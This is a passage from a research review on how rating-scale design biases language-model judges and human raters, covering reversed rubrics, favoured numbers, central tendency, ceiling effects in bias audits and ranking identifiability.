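To compare the two directions, Kim and colleagues convert each reversed score by subtracting it from the sum of the scale's lowest and highest numbers. On a scale from 1 to 5, that sum is 6, so a reversed 1 becomes a 5. They then count how often the normal and converted scores match exactly.

Some scores would differ anyway, because judges don't always repeat their own scores, even with the randomness setting at zero. Kim and colleagues therefore also run the normal rubric twice and calculate:

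deficit = match rate of two normal runs − match rate of a normal and a reversed run

These are the results for four of their seven judges on SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 news summaries:

| Judge | Two normal runs | Normal and reversed | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |

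Gemma-4-31B and gpt-5.4 have almost the same match rate between directions. But Gemma's ratings are nearly always the same when nothing changes, so reversal accounts for most of its mismatches, while most of gpt-5.4's would have occurred anyway. Subtracting the match rate between directions from the match rate on unchanged repeats slightly understates the effect of reversal on erratic judges, because their noise hides some of the disagreement it causes. Dividing the rates instead gives a similar result, with reversal removing 17% of Gemma's repeatable matches and about 5% of gpt-5.4's.

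Across seven judges and five benchmarks, 30 of the 35 deficits exceeded 0.02, which Kim and colleagues treat as the smallest difference of practical interest. In 25 cases, the confidence interval lay entirely above zero. The largest deficit, 0.333, was Gemma's on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions scored from 1 to 10. A Qwen model with 122 billion parameters had larger deficits than one with 27 billion on four of the five benchmarks.

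Reversing the rubric changed many of gpt-4o-mini's scores but made them only slightly less consistent from run to run. Kim and colleagues repeated the judge's reversed run on part of SummEval. Two normal runs matched on 90.2% of scores, two reversed runs on 86.6%, and a normal and a reversed run on 65.0%, so inconsistency alone does not explain the change.

Some of the deficit may also come from a contradiction in the reversed prompts. The normal prompts tell the judge to give a 5, the "top score", only to a nearly flawless answer. Kim and colleagues write that the reversed prompts differ only in the score scale, but the paper doesn't include those prompts. If they kept the instruction about giving a 5, it contradicted the reversed scale.

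Describing every level of the scale did not help much. The SummEval prompt names only the two ends of the scale, while BiGGen-Bench, a collection of 2,780 chatbot answers, describes all five levels for each question. The seven deficits average 0.094 on SummEval and 0.082 on BiGGen-Bench. Long prompts did reduce the bias in the toxicity experiment by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, but those prompts also included scored examples.

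The criterion being judged may matter more. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their largest deficit on coherence or relevance and their smallest on consistency, which a judge can check against the original article. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely less on numbers when they have something external to check against. They call this a hypothesis because safety, whose standards are fairly explicit, was among the most affected criteria on BiGGen-Bench.

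As with signed scales, partition dependence cannot explain these deficits, because the levels stay the same.

### Averaging the two directions

Kim and colleagues propose scoring every answer in both directions and averaging the normal score with the converted one. Compared with a single normal run, this improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. On the three benchmarks of answer pairs, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases and fell in two.

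However, averaging any two runs can help, because it reduces noise and allows half points, which break ties. To account for this, Kim and colleagues compared a mixture of one normal and one reversed run with two normal runs and with two reversed runs, using four judges on five benchmarks. The mixture did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of the 20 cases. Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench was 2.8 percentage points higher with the mixture than with two normal runs, but only 0.2 points higher than with two reversed runs. Most of that gain apparently came from the reversed rubric, which suited Gemma better. On SummEval, the mixture did slightly worse than two normal runs.

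A simple calculation shows another limit. Suppose each score is 80% the judge's impression and 20% a pull toward the number 4:

| Impression | Normal score | Converted reversed score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (excellent) | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 1 (very poor) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The normal scores lean upward and the converted ones lean downward, so averaging them cancels the lean. But excellent and very poor outputs are 3.2 points apart in every column, instead of the 4 points that the judge detected. Averaging has replaced a bias toward 4 with a bias toward the middle of the scale, which would not help a safety team that needs to find the most severe outputs.

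The order of a rubric's options also affects scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges favour options at certain positions in the list, as they might in a multiple-choice test. Averaging over a few random orders reduced the resulting error for most models, but improved agreement with people mainly for models with a strong position bias.

Developers can also remove the numbers. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* replaced the scores 1 to 5 with the grades E to A, which changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores on four benchmarks. Some of these changes could be noise, since there was no repeated run for comparison. The letters didn't make the judge more accurate, possibly because letter grades introduce biases of their own. On the two benchmarks with human ratings, its rank correlation with those ratings went from 0.567 to 0.563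 and from 0.553 to 0.556.

### Where the favourite numbers come from

Early language-model judges clearly gave some scores more often than others. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rated summaries from 1 to 100, but most scores fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at 90 and 95. *CBEval* (2024) found that models grading student essays from 1 to 100 gave multiples of 5 disproportionately often, most often 65. People round in the same way, and models may have learned this from human writing.

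Asato and colleagues cite a later paper by Fujinuma on "score range bias", in which a judge's output depends heavily on the range the prompt allows. The judge that favoured 7.0 on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2 is an extreme example.

Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, examined alignment, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, as a possible cause of numerical bias. They had four small models rate translations, corrected sentences and the difficulty of words on a scale from 0 to 9, before and after this training. Translation and correction scores varied before alignment but clustered around 8 afterwards, regardless of the human ratings.

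The evidence is weaker than this contrast suggests. Sato and colleagues measure how much scores cluster by using kurtosis, which is high when most scores sit at one peak and a few lie far away. Alignment raised kurtosis in all 12 comparisons on corrected sentences, but in only 15 of 28 on translations. Kurtosis can also miss scores that a judge overuses, because a judge that gave only 2s and 8s, equally often, would get the lowest possible value.

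Sato and colleagues suspect that the unaligned models' scores varied partly because those models sometimes answered at random. The aligned versions agreed better with people in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons. Alignment therefore seems to strengthen some models' preferences for particular numbers while making their ratings more useful overall. Of the remedies Sato and colleagues tried, changing the score range worked best, but the best range differed between models and tasks.

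### Correcting scores with random numbers

Asato and colleagues try to measure a model's favourites directly. They ask it for random integers within the scale's range and record the probability it gives to each. A model with no favourites would give every number the same probability. For each number *y*, the correction is

B(*y*) = log U(*y*) − log P(*y*)

where U(*y*) is the equal share and P(*y*) is the model's actual probability of producing that number at random. When the model later judges a text, they add λB(*y*) to its raw score for each number before converting these raw scores into probabilities. The strength λ has to be tuned on texts with human ratings. The final rating is the average of the levels, weighted by the corrected probabilities.

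On a scale from 0 to 4, each score's equal share is 0.2. Suppose a model asked for random numbers gives 4 a probability of 0.5 and 0 a probability of 0.05. The correction is log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for 4 and log(0.2/0.05) = 1.39 for 0. With λ at 0.5, the corrections cut the odds of a 4 against a 0 to about a third.

Asato and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One version of the method asks for random numbers alone, and the other first describes the rating task. The table gives average rank correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. The last column is an older method, contextual calibration, which measures the model's preferences by having it rate an empty input such as "N/A":

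| Task | No correction | Random numbers | Random numbers with task | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (HelpSteer2) | 13.0 | 14.4 | 13.8 | 15.6 |
| Coherence of summaries | 34.4 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 36.8 |
| Similarity of sentences | 61.9 | 65.0 | 71.5 | 68.1 |
| Relatedness of sentences | 56.3 | 58.1 | 61.7 | 62.8 |

Describing the task helped on three of the four tasks, which suggests that the numbers a model tends to choose depend on what it is told it is rating. But the gain of 9.6 on sentence similarity comes mostly from Llama, which rose from 7 to 47. The other four models improved by an average of 2.2. The older method was also better on two tasks.

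HelpSteer2 is the most informative case because the correction largely failed there. The most common human rating was 4, but four of the five models favored 3 for most answers. The models showed little preference for 3 when asked for random numbers, so the correction made 3 even more likely. Asato and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited ability of small models.

The prompt's wording could also explain the many 3s. It reserves a 4 for answers that respond "perfectly and comprehensively" and gives a 3 to successful answers that could be slightly more complete. Since almost any answer could be slightly more complete, a judge that took these words literally would give many 3s. Measuring which numbers the judge favors when asked to pick at random would not reveal this cause.

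Other favourites fit this pattern. GPT-4o favours 4 on scales from 1 to 5, and the aligned models in the experiment by Sato and colleagues favoured 8 on a scale from 0 to 9. Each favourite is close to the top, so the judges may be favouring the meaning "good but not perfect" rather than the digit itself. Reversing the numbers tests this. A judge that favours the meaning should show no deficit, because it will write 2 instead of 4 on a reversed scale from 1 to 5, while a judge that favours the digit should show one. By this test, gpt-4o-mini depends heavily on digits and gpt-5.4 much less.

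### Leniency and central tendency

Leniency is a tendency to rate too favourably, and central tendency is a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. Both leave some levels almost unused, which is the opposite of what a pull toward using every level equally would do.

Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, had GPT-5-mini rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies. On a five-level scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", it gave about 60% of them the middle rating. Rilke and Sliwka then defined the levels as fifths of the group, so that 20% of the executives belonged in each. The model put one executive (0.2%) in the lowest fifth and 3.4% in the next. Rating five executives per prompt raised the share in the lowest fifth to only 0.8%.

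They suggest that models learned this reluctance from writing about business leaders, which is mostly positive. The task is also hard because the model has to place each executive relative to hundreds of others without a list of results.

GPT-5-mini did better when quality was easier to observe. Rilke and Sliwka created job applications at five quality levels, in roughly equal numbers. When the model rated them five at a time and the rating levels were defined as fifths, it put about 20% in each. An accurate rater would have done the same, so this isn't evidence of a bias toward equal use. With the vaguer labels, the model rated the same applications too generously, mostly giving the weakest ones a 2 or a 3.

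In a third study, GPT-5-mini rated people who had typed text from hard-to-read images. The prompt gave one page of a worker's results and the average and spread for all workers. Leniency and central tendency disappeared when the levels were fifths, even though the model rated one worker at a time. With the vaguer labels, 56.5% of ratings still fell in the middle. Giving the model the distribution was therefore not enough, because a label like "meets expectations" leaves the expectations undefined.

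One drawback of rating items together is that the grouping can change the ratings. In *Judged in Company*, regrouping the texts changed the written level of 16% to 39% of them, 1.6 to 2.9 times as many as rewording the instruction did.

Central tendency also appears in medical ratings. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had models score clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment, where 0 means unrecognizable and 5 means accurate. The 597 drawings were spread almost evenly across the six levels. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and gave a 5 to only 22 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Adding 30 scored example drawings to the prompt raised the share of deserved 5s that it gave from 22% to 52%, but the share of deserved 0s only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical language, in case it made the model cautious, lowered the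 share of deserved 5s to 5%.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a rater can't score a perfect drawing too high. A conventional image model trained on these drawings gives an estimate of that part, with errors toward the middle in 25.6% of its scores. GPT-5 made such errors in 34.0% of its scores, so language models do seem to add some bias of their own.

In Zhang and colleagues' data, GPT-5 was slightly more likely to give a 5 to a drawing that deserved a 4 than to one that deserved a 5, which suggests that it had trouble telling the two levels apart. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that it could recognize excellent drawings but avoided the top score, citing 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and received a 5. If GPT-5 were merely reluctant to use 5, however, the few 5s it gave should have gone mainly to the best drawings. Reluctance is a better explanation at the bottom of the scale,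 where GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved it and to only two of those that deserved a 1.

Neither tendency is universal. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), models predicted how people would rate videos. Qwen's predictions clustered near the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.82, compared with 1.43 for people's ratings. Gemini's predictions were too low, averaging 2.66, compared with 3.51 for people. In *PsychAgent* (2026), a newer Gemini model rated simulated counsellors with a detailed rubric, and its average rating was within 0.05 points of each of the two human raters' averages.

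### What "partition dependence" means for a model

People dividing a total lean toward equal shares, but language-model judges often concentrate their ratings on a few levels. The lowest fifth held 0.2% of chief executives, so by the same calculation as for the red-teaming scores, equal shares had a weight of at most 0.01, far below the 0.3 in the earlier examples.

Two points weaken the contrast between people and models. In the studies that Rilke and Sliwka review, human managers also rarely use the lowest two of five levels and favour the middle level or the one above it. Some of the difference is therefore between dividing a total and rating items one at a time, rather than between people and models. Also, a judge that thought all five levels equally likely, but had to give a single score, might sensibly choose 3 every time, because 3 is never more than two levels off. The probabilities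 a model gives each score would be better evidence, and the random-number experiments show that these are uneven too, at least when it has no text to judge.

The linear model can accommodate uneven preferences by replacing the equal shares with whatever shares the judge starts from. Suppose a judge with no evidence puts half its probability on the second-highest number and divides the rest equally among the others. Starting from the four levels of none, minor, moderate and severe, numbered 0 to 3, splitting one level changes its combined share of ratings as follows, with a weight of 0.3:

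| Level split in two | Starting from equal shares | Starting from a favourite number |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | +4.5 points | +2.5 points |
| Moderate | +4.5 points | +3.8 points |
| Severe | +4.5 points | +13.8 points |

Splitting "severe" has the largest effect because it changes the label on the judge's favourite number from "moderate" to "severe". Reversing the numbers would reveal this. If 0 stood for the worst harm, splitting "severe" would add only 2.5 points for the judge with a favourite number, but still 4.5 for the one that starts from equal shares.

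"Partition dependence" can therefore describe a model's behaviour if splitting a level raises its combined share of ratings whether the numbers run up or down the scale. Using the term should not imply the psychologists' explanation, because a model could show the effect without starting from equal shares. Researchers would also have to rule out the possibility that the model favours certain positions in the list, since a split could change which levels occupy those positions, just as it could change which levels have the numbers the model favours.

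Correcting a model's number preferences could even create the human bias. Suppose a text gives a judge no information, so its probabilities are the same as when it picks random numbers. With λ at 1, the method of Asato and colleagues makes these probabilities equal. The corrected judge then has an ignorance prior, so splitting a level in two would raise the total probability it gives to that level.

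## Model comparisons and bias audits based on bounded scores

Scale effects are most harmful when they change a conclusion, such as which chatbot is safer or whether a model treats two groups of people alike. The problem can begin with the choice of judge, before any comparison is made.

### Choosing a judge when several ratings are reasonable

Developers usually validate a language-model judge by checking how often its ratings match people's. Many of these checks use forced choice, which requires people to pick exactly one level for each answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that several ratings can be reasonable for the same item. A careful annotator could call the chatbot's advice about a missed dose "minor", because most patients would come to no harm, or "moderate", because the missing warning could hurt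 someone.

An alternative to forced choice is the response set, in which raters mark every level they find acceptable. Suppose "minor" and "moderate" are both acceptable for 40 of 100 answers, and the other 60 each have only one acceptable level. Under forced choice, people happen to mark all 40 as moderate. Judge A marks those 40 as minor and rates the other 60 correctly. Judge B marks the 40 as moderate but gets 15 of the other 60 wrong. Judge B agrees with the forced-choice ratings more often, on 85 answers to Judge A's 60, but Judge A gives an acceptable rating to all 100 answers and Judge B to only 85.

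| | Matches people's forced choices | Falls within people's response sets |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60% | 100% |
| Judge B | 85% | 85% |

A developer using forced choice would pick judge B, although 15 of its ratings are unacceptable and none of judge A's are.

Guerdan and colleagues compared forced choice and response sets as ways of choosing a judge, using 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by forced choice performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In an earlier abstract, they reported eight models and 30%. Both percentages are worst cases, so the loss on a typical task may be much smaller.

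Forced choice may also allow partition dependence. If raters choose at random between "minor" and "moderate" on the 40 ambiguous answers, "moderate" gets about 20. If the scale splits "moderate" into "moderate" and "serious", and raters find all three levels acceptable, the two new levels together get about 27. With response sets, raters don't need to choose at random, so they should accept "minor" for the same number of answers on either scale.

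### How a ceiling can create a group difference

Suppose a developer updates a chatbot and has raters score its English and Swahili answers from 1 to 5 before and after. The update improves both by exactly 1 point on the latent score:

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, latent score | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| English, recorded score | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Swahili, latent and recorded score | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

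The update helped English and Swahili speakers equally and left the gap between the languages at 1.5 points, but the scale has no level above 5, so half of the English gain is not recorded. This loss at the end of a scale is called censoring. An analyst who subtracts one recorded gain from the other, a method known as difference-in-differences, would wrongly conclude that the update helped Swahili speakers twice as much and narrowed the gap to 1.0.

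In the table, all answers in a language are equally good. If their latent scores instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the recorded gains are 0.50 and 0.92, so the false difference shrinks only slightly.

Differences between ordinal levels are not well defined, even if no answer reaches the top of the scale. For this reason, Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, considers the usual difference-in-differences method inappropriate for ordinal data.

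Censoring can also be harmless. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which studied whether personalized AI-written scenarios make policy risks feel closer, checked whether a ceiling had hidden some of the scenarios' effect on attitudes. It used a Tobit model, which treats a 5 on a 1 to 5 scale as "5 or higher" and a 1 as "1 or lower". In the first experiment, the check gave no evidence that the ceiling had hidden an effect.

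Raising the ceiling seems a more direct check, but it can also shift answers that the old ceiling didn't cut off. In YouGov's *How do scale ceilings affect “compensation demand” survey responses?*, people used a slider to say how much they would need to be paid to make a video about their political beliefs. The slider started at $0 and had a randomly varied maximum. The maximum both cut off high answers and shifted answers in general, much as the range of options did in the television survey. A change after raising the maximum could therefore come from either effect.

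Rounding can create false differences even in the middle of a scale. Suppose a model rates how anxious it thinks people are. Its latent score is 2.0 for a person with neither of two identities, 2.3 for someone with either one, and 2.6 for someone with both. Each identity adds 0.3 to the latent score, but the rounded ratings are 2, 2, 2 and 3, so it looks as if only the combination matters.

Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, studied this problem in audits of intersectional bias, in which a model treats a combination of identities differently from what the separate identities would predict. They used language models' ratings of invented Indian personas to build datasets in which identities had separate effects but no combined ones. They then counted how many datasets produced at least one false alarm:

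| Method | Continuous answers | Answers rounded to 4 or 5 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Their own test | 8.7% | 20.0% |
| Regression on each question | 9.3% | 99.3% |

Rahul and colleagues also generated the data in the two columns differently, so rounding may not account for the whole increase. However, a separate control showed that rounding caused their own test's extra alarms.

Rounding does not explain everything the test finds in real models. Across 13 open models, the test flagged an average of 22 of 738 subgroups, while in the rounded datasets, rounding alone made only about 3 subgroups depart from the sum of their separate effects. The combination of gender identity and sexual orientation also accounted for the most flags in every model, which would be surprising if rounding were the main cause.

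### The same order, with different gaps

The bottom of a scale can matter as much as the top. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) measured how far eight chatbots encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. A language model played users who treated the chatbot as a person, bonded with it or grew more dependent on it. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored the replies in 800 conversations on several signals, each rated 0 ("boundary-maintaining"), 1 ("neutral"), 2 ("mildly reinforcing") or 3 ("actively reinforcing").

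| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of turns scored 0 | 52.4% | 8.9% |
| Average score | 0.60 | 1.26 |
| Highest chatbot's average divided by the lowest's | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Significant increases under pressure, out of 24 | 22 | 12 |
| Decreases under pressure, out of 24 | 1 | 8 |

The Claude judge and GPT-5.2 ranked the eight chatbots in almost the same order. Their rank correlation was 0.98, the value that results from swapping one neighbouring pair. This agreement is some evidence that the Claude judge did not favour the Claude chatbots, which had the lowest scores.

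Even with a single judge, the ratio of 7.1 would depend on how the levels are numbered. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the lowest chatbot an average of 0.139 and the highest 0.987. If the four levels were numbered 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, the same judgments would give averages of 1.139 and 1.987, and the ratio would fall to 1.7. "Seven times as much" makes sense only if 0 means none of the quality, but 0 on this scale means that the chatbot maintained a boundary.

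The 24 comparisons in the table compare each chatbot's conversations under three kinds of pressure with its own conversations without pressure. In 10 of them, the judges disagreed on whether the change was a significant increase, and in 7 they disagreed on its direction. Singh and colleagues attribute this to a floor effect. GPT-5.2's scores for conversations without pressure averaged 1.21, compared with 0.29 for Claude Sonnet 4, which left GPT-5.2's scores less room to increase. The researchers suspect that GPT-5.2 applied one rubric clause too widely. That clause scores ordinary empathy toward a distressed user as 1 instead of 0, but only on the signals for dependency.

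A high floor explains smaller increases better than decreases. The scores may have fallen because GPT-5.2 took the labels literally. Help with homework is neutral, so it gets a 1. If the user then becomes attached and the chatbot says that it can't replace friends, that reply maintains a boundary and gets a 0. Pressure would therefore lower the scores of the chatbots that resist it best, and both Claude chatbots did score lower under all three kinds of pressure. On this reading, the scale is bipolar, running from resistance through neutrality to encouragement, but it is numbered like a unipolar one.

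The usual check on judges did little to reveal how weakly they agreed about conversations with the same chatbot. Their overall scores for the 800 conversations had a rank correlation of 0.80, but the average correlation within a single chatbot was only 0.47. Most of the agreement came from large differences between chatbots, which don't show whether one chatbot changes under pressure.

Other comparisons show that a judge can exaggerate gaps or shrink them. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater compared raw decompiled code with versions tidied up by a language model. Their rankings were similar (correlation 0.77), but the judge reported a gap 2.8 times as large as the human did. With one rater and 20 pairs, it is unclear whose estimate was more accurate.

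*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found the opposite pattern in essays scored from 0 to 1,000. The judges averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below them on the strongest fifth, which narrowed the gap between the two groups by 278 points. Some narrowing is inevitable, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that the human graders happened to overrate.

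A score difference can be easier to interpret when compared with the gap between answers known to be correct and incorrect. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated correct answers 1.59 points higher than incorrect ones on a scale from 1 to 5. When the judges could see the right answer, the gap rose to 3.30 points. A half-point improvement is therefore 31% of the gap in the first case and 15% in the second.

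### Why three levels are harder than two

Even the order of two chatbots may be uncertain. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked when a judge's scores reveal the true ranking if nobody has checked the answers. They make two main assumptions: the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates for every chatbot (constancy), and better answers are less likely to get the lowest score.

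With two levels, these assumptions are enough. Suppose a share *p* of a chatbot's answers are good, and the judge passes a share *a* of good answers and *b* of bad ones. The observed pass rate is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*)

As long as *a* is larger than *b*, a chatbot with more good answers gets a higher pass rate. The developer can rank the chatbots without knowing *a* or *b*, although the true shares of good answers remain unknown.

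With three or more levels, the same scores can be consistent with opposite rankings. Suppose a judge rates 100 answers from each of two chatbots as poor, fair or good, worth 1, 2 and 3 points:

| | Poor | Fair | Good | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X, judge's scores | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Chatbot Y, judge's scores | 40 | 15 | 45 | 2.05 |
| Chatbot X, if the judge marks a quarter of fair answers as poor | 0 | 80 | 20 | 2.20 |
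| Chatbot Y, if the judge marks a quarter of fair answers as poor | 35 | 20 | 45 | 2.10 |

Y is better if the judge makes no mistakes, but X is better if the judge marks a quarter of fair answers as poor and makes no other mistakes. Both possibilities satisfy the assumptions and produce the same scores, so collecting more scores from this judge would never show whether X or Y is better.

The theorem shows only that some chatbots can't be ranked this way. If two chatbots' scores are very different, their order may be the same under every plausible pattern of mistakes by the judge. Prior knowledge about those mistakes also narrows the possibilities, and Vossler and colleagues build such knowledge into a statistical model.

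Merging levels afterwards does not recover the advantage of a two-level scale. If "fair" and "good" both count as a pass in the example, and the judge marks a quarter of fair answers as poor, it passes 80 of X's 100 acceptable answers (80%) but 60 of Y's 65 (92%), so constancy no longer holds. The rates differ because a larger share of X's acceptable answers are fair, and the judge is more likely to mark fair answers as poor than good ones.

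Failures of constancy can reverse a result even when the judge used a two-level scale from the start. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives the example of an update that raises the true pass rate by 2 percentage points, to 65%. A judge that is 3 points less likely to recognize good answers from the new version reports a 0.25-point fall in the pass rate. This happens, for example, if the judge passes 92% of the old version's good answers, 89% of the new version's and 7% of bad answers from either.

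### Rating and ranking in bias audits

The number of levels can also affect findings of bias among human raters. A study quoted in Mother Jones' *What the hell?* (2019) found that raters hesitated to give women the top score on a 10-point scale, and that a 6-point scale reduced the gap between women and men. According to the study, a 10 suggests perfection and so brings out stereotypes about brilliance, while a 6 doesn't. The smaller gap alone doesn't prove that raters' impressions became fairer, because an easier-to-reach top score can hide differences they still perceive.

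Language models' judgments might similarly depend on the format of the question. In a benchmark about charitable aid, Lukk (2026) found that models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalized some minority groups when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They made 40,726 requests to five models, using names to signal applicants' race and gender. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants.

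The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants', which is equivalent to moving one application in 21 up by one level. This difference is about half the advantage in the aid benchmark.

The evidence against a reversal is stronger in hiring than in lending or triage. After adding more hiring rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty as large as the biggest one in the aid benchmark, 0.067 of a rank position. They could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage.

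The rules about ties may explain part of the disagreement. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, whereas the aid benchmark required a strict order. The models always tied four applications that differed only in the names. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties aren't specific to race. Without the option to tie, the models would have had to order identical applications arbitrarily, perhaps by their position in the list.

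Applicants listed first gained 0.11 of a rank position, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between racial groups in the rankings was 0.049. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect of list order is larger than the racial difference, but an auditor who always listed one group first could still mistake that effect for racial bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that audit verdicts reflect an audit's design more than demographic bias. But their three formats all led to the same verdict, so the experiment supports the claim that position can distort an audit more strongly than the claim that switching from ratings to rankings changes the verdict.

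### Which conclusions survive

A developer can check whether a conclusion depends on the scale by calculating it on several. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) compares a gain on a benchmark's easy items, where accuracy rose from 17% to 62%, with a gain on real data, where it rose from 57% to 66%. The benchmark gain was larger in percentage points, in log-odds and in the fraction of remaining errors removed. But the share of the benchmark gain missing from the real data was 78.5%, 80.3% or 60.0% depending on the scale, so no single figure holds across all three.

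Partition dependence would affect claims in a similar way. Suppose the evidence alone would lead raters to mark 10% of chatbot A's answers and 2% of chatbot B's as severe. With a weight of 0.3 on equal shares, the linear model predicts:

| | Evidence alone | Four levels | "Severe" split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A, severe or worse | 10% | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Chatbot B, severe or worse | 2% | 8.9% | 13.4% |
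| Gap | 8 points | 5.6 points | 5.6 points |
| Ratio | 5.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

A is worse than B on either scale, and splitting "severe" doesn't change the gap between them. But the claim that A produces five times as many severe answers would no longer hold, and each chatbot's own percentage would change.

The order of the two chatbots stays the same here only because the weight is the same for both. In a bias audit, raters may know one group's language or culture less well and so rely more on equal shares. Suppose 10% of the answers in each of two languages deserve to be called severe, but the weight on equal shares is 0.3 for the less familiar language and 0.1 for the other. On a four-level scale, raters would mark 14.5% and 11.5% as severe. Splitting "severe" into two levels would raise these figures to 19% and 13%, doubling the gap from 3 to 6 percentage points even though the true rates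 are equal.

A yes-or-no question would make the false gap even larger, with predicted shares of 22% and 14%. A two-level scale preserves a ranking only if raters make the same mistakes for both groups. An auditor would need to test that on answers whose severity is known.

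## Scale designs and statistical corrections compared

A team that knows its ratings depend on the scale can change what it asks raters or adjust the ratings afterwards. Most proposals deal with strictness (a rater's overall tendency to rate the same outputs higher or lower than others do) or spacing (the distances between levels). A method can correct both without removing partition dependence.

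### Levels tied to facts and examples

Written definitions work best when a level stands for something a rater can check. Kim and colleagues tested this on their scale from 6.2 to 7.2, where the judge favoured 7.0. One prompt listed the permitted scores, and another told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer. The table shows how often normalized scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from those on a 0 to 5 scale:

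| Added instruction | Mathematics problems | Difficult chatbot prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 97.1% |
| List of permitted scores | 25.4% | 93.7% |
| What earns the maximum | 3.2% | 71.6% |

Defining the maximum helped much more with mathematics, probably because whether an answer is "fully correct" is a matter of fact, while whether a chatbot's answer is "excellent" is a matter of opinion. The instruction also defines only the top of the scale, so it gives the judge no guidance on how far below 7.2 to score an answer that is good but not excellent.

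Scored examples can define a scale's intermediate levels. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a prompt that shows the judge another answer from the same category and its score. The judge model produces that score itself, so if the judge is lenient, the example's score will be too high. The judge's scores may become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Human-scored examples avoid this problem but cost more.

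Examples don't make people fully consistent either. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017), crowdworkers rated how positive or negative words and phrases were, from −4 to +4. The instructions gave example words for −4, 0 and +4. When workers rated 180 of the terms again, within minutes or days, 37% of the ratings changed, by an average of 1.27 points. The examples may still have helped, but the experiment had no version without them for comparison.

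### Checklists

A checklist replaces the levels of a rating scale with yes-or-no criteria and adds up the points. Raters no longer have to choose between "moderate" and "severe", and developers can see why an output scored badly. But somebody has to choose the criteria and decide how finely to divide them, which creates a new partition. As with rubric rewards, splitting a criterion can give its subject more weight even if raters make no mistakes.

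Partition dependence could add to this. Suppose 10% of outputs encourage physical harm, half of them self-harm and half violence against others. With a weight of 0.3 on equal shares, a rater says yes to "encourages physical harm" for 22% of outputs, as in the earlier yes-or-no example. If the checklist has separate criteria for self-harm and violence, she says yes to each for 18.5%. The average output then gets 0.37 points instead of 0.22. Correct answers would give it 0.10 under either checklist. A team could test for this by giving each checklist to a comparable group of raters.

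In the nearest existing experiment, *LLM Judges as Raters*, language models graded Brazilian exam essays with either one overall score from 0 to 1,000 or five sub-scores from 0 to 200 each. The change shifted judges' strictness by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, but in different directions for different judges. The experiment also changed the range of each score, so it doesn't isolate the effect of splitting a score into criteria.

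Criteria scored in the same prompt can also influence one another through a halo effect, in which the judge's overall impression affects every sub-score. Scoring each criterion in a separate prompt reduced the unexplained correlation between sub-scores from 0.31 to 0.16, but required five times as many requests.

### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling removes the levels altogether. A rater sees a few items at a time, usually four, and picks the one with the most of some quality and the one with the least. If she picks A as the most severe of four outputs and D as the least, she has settled five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B against C. Each item's score is

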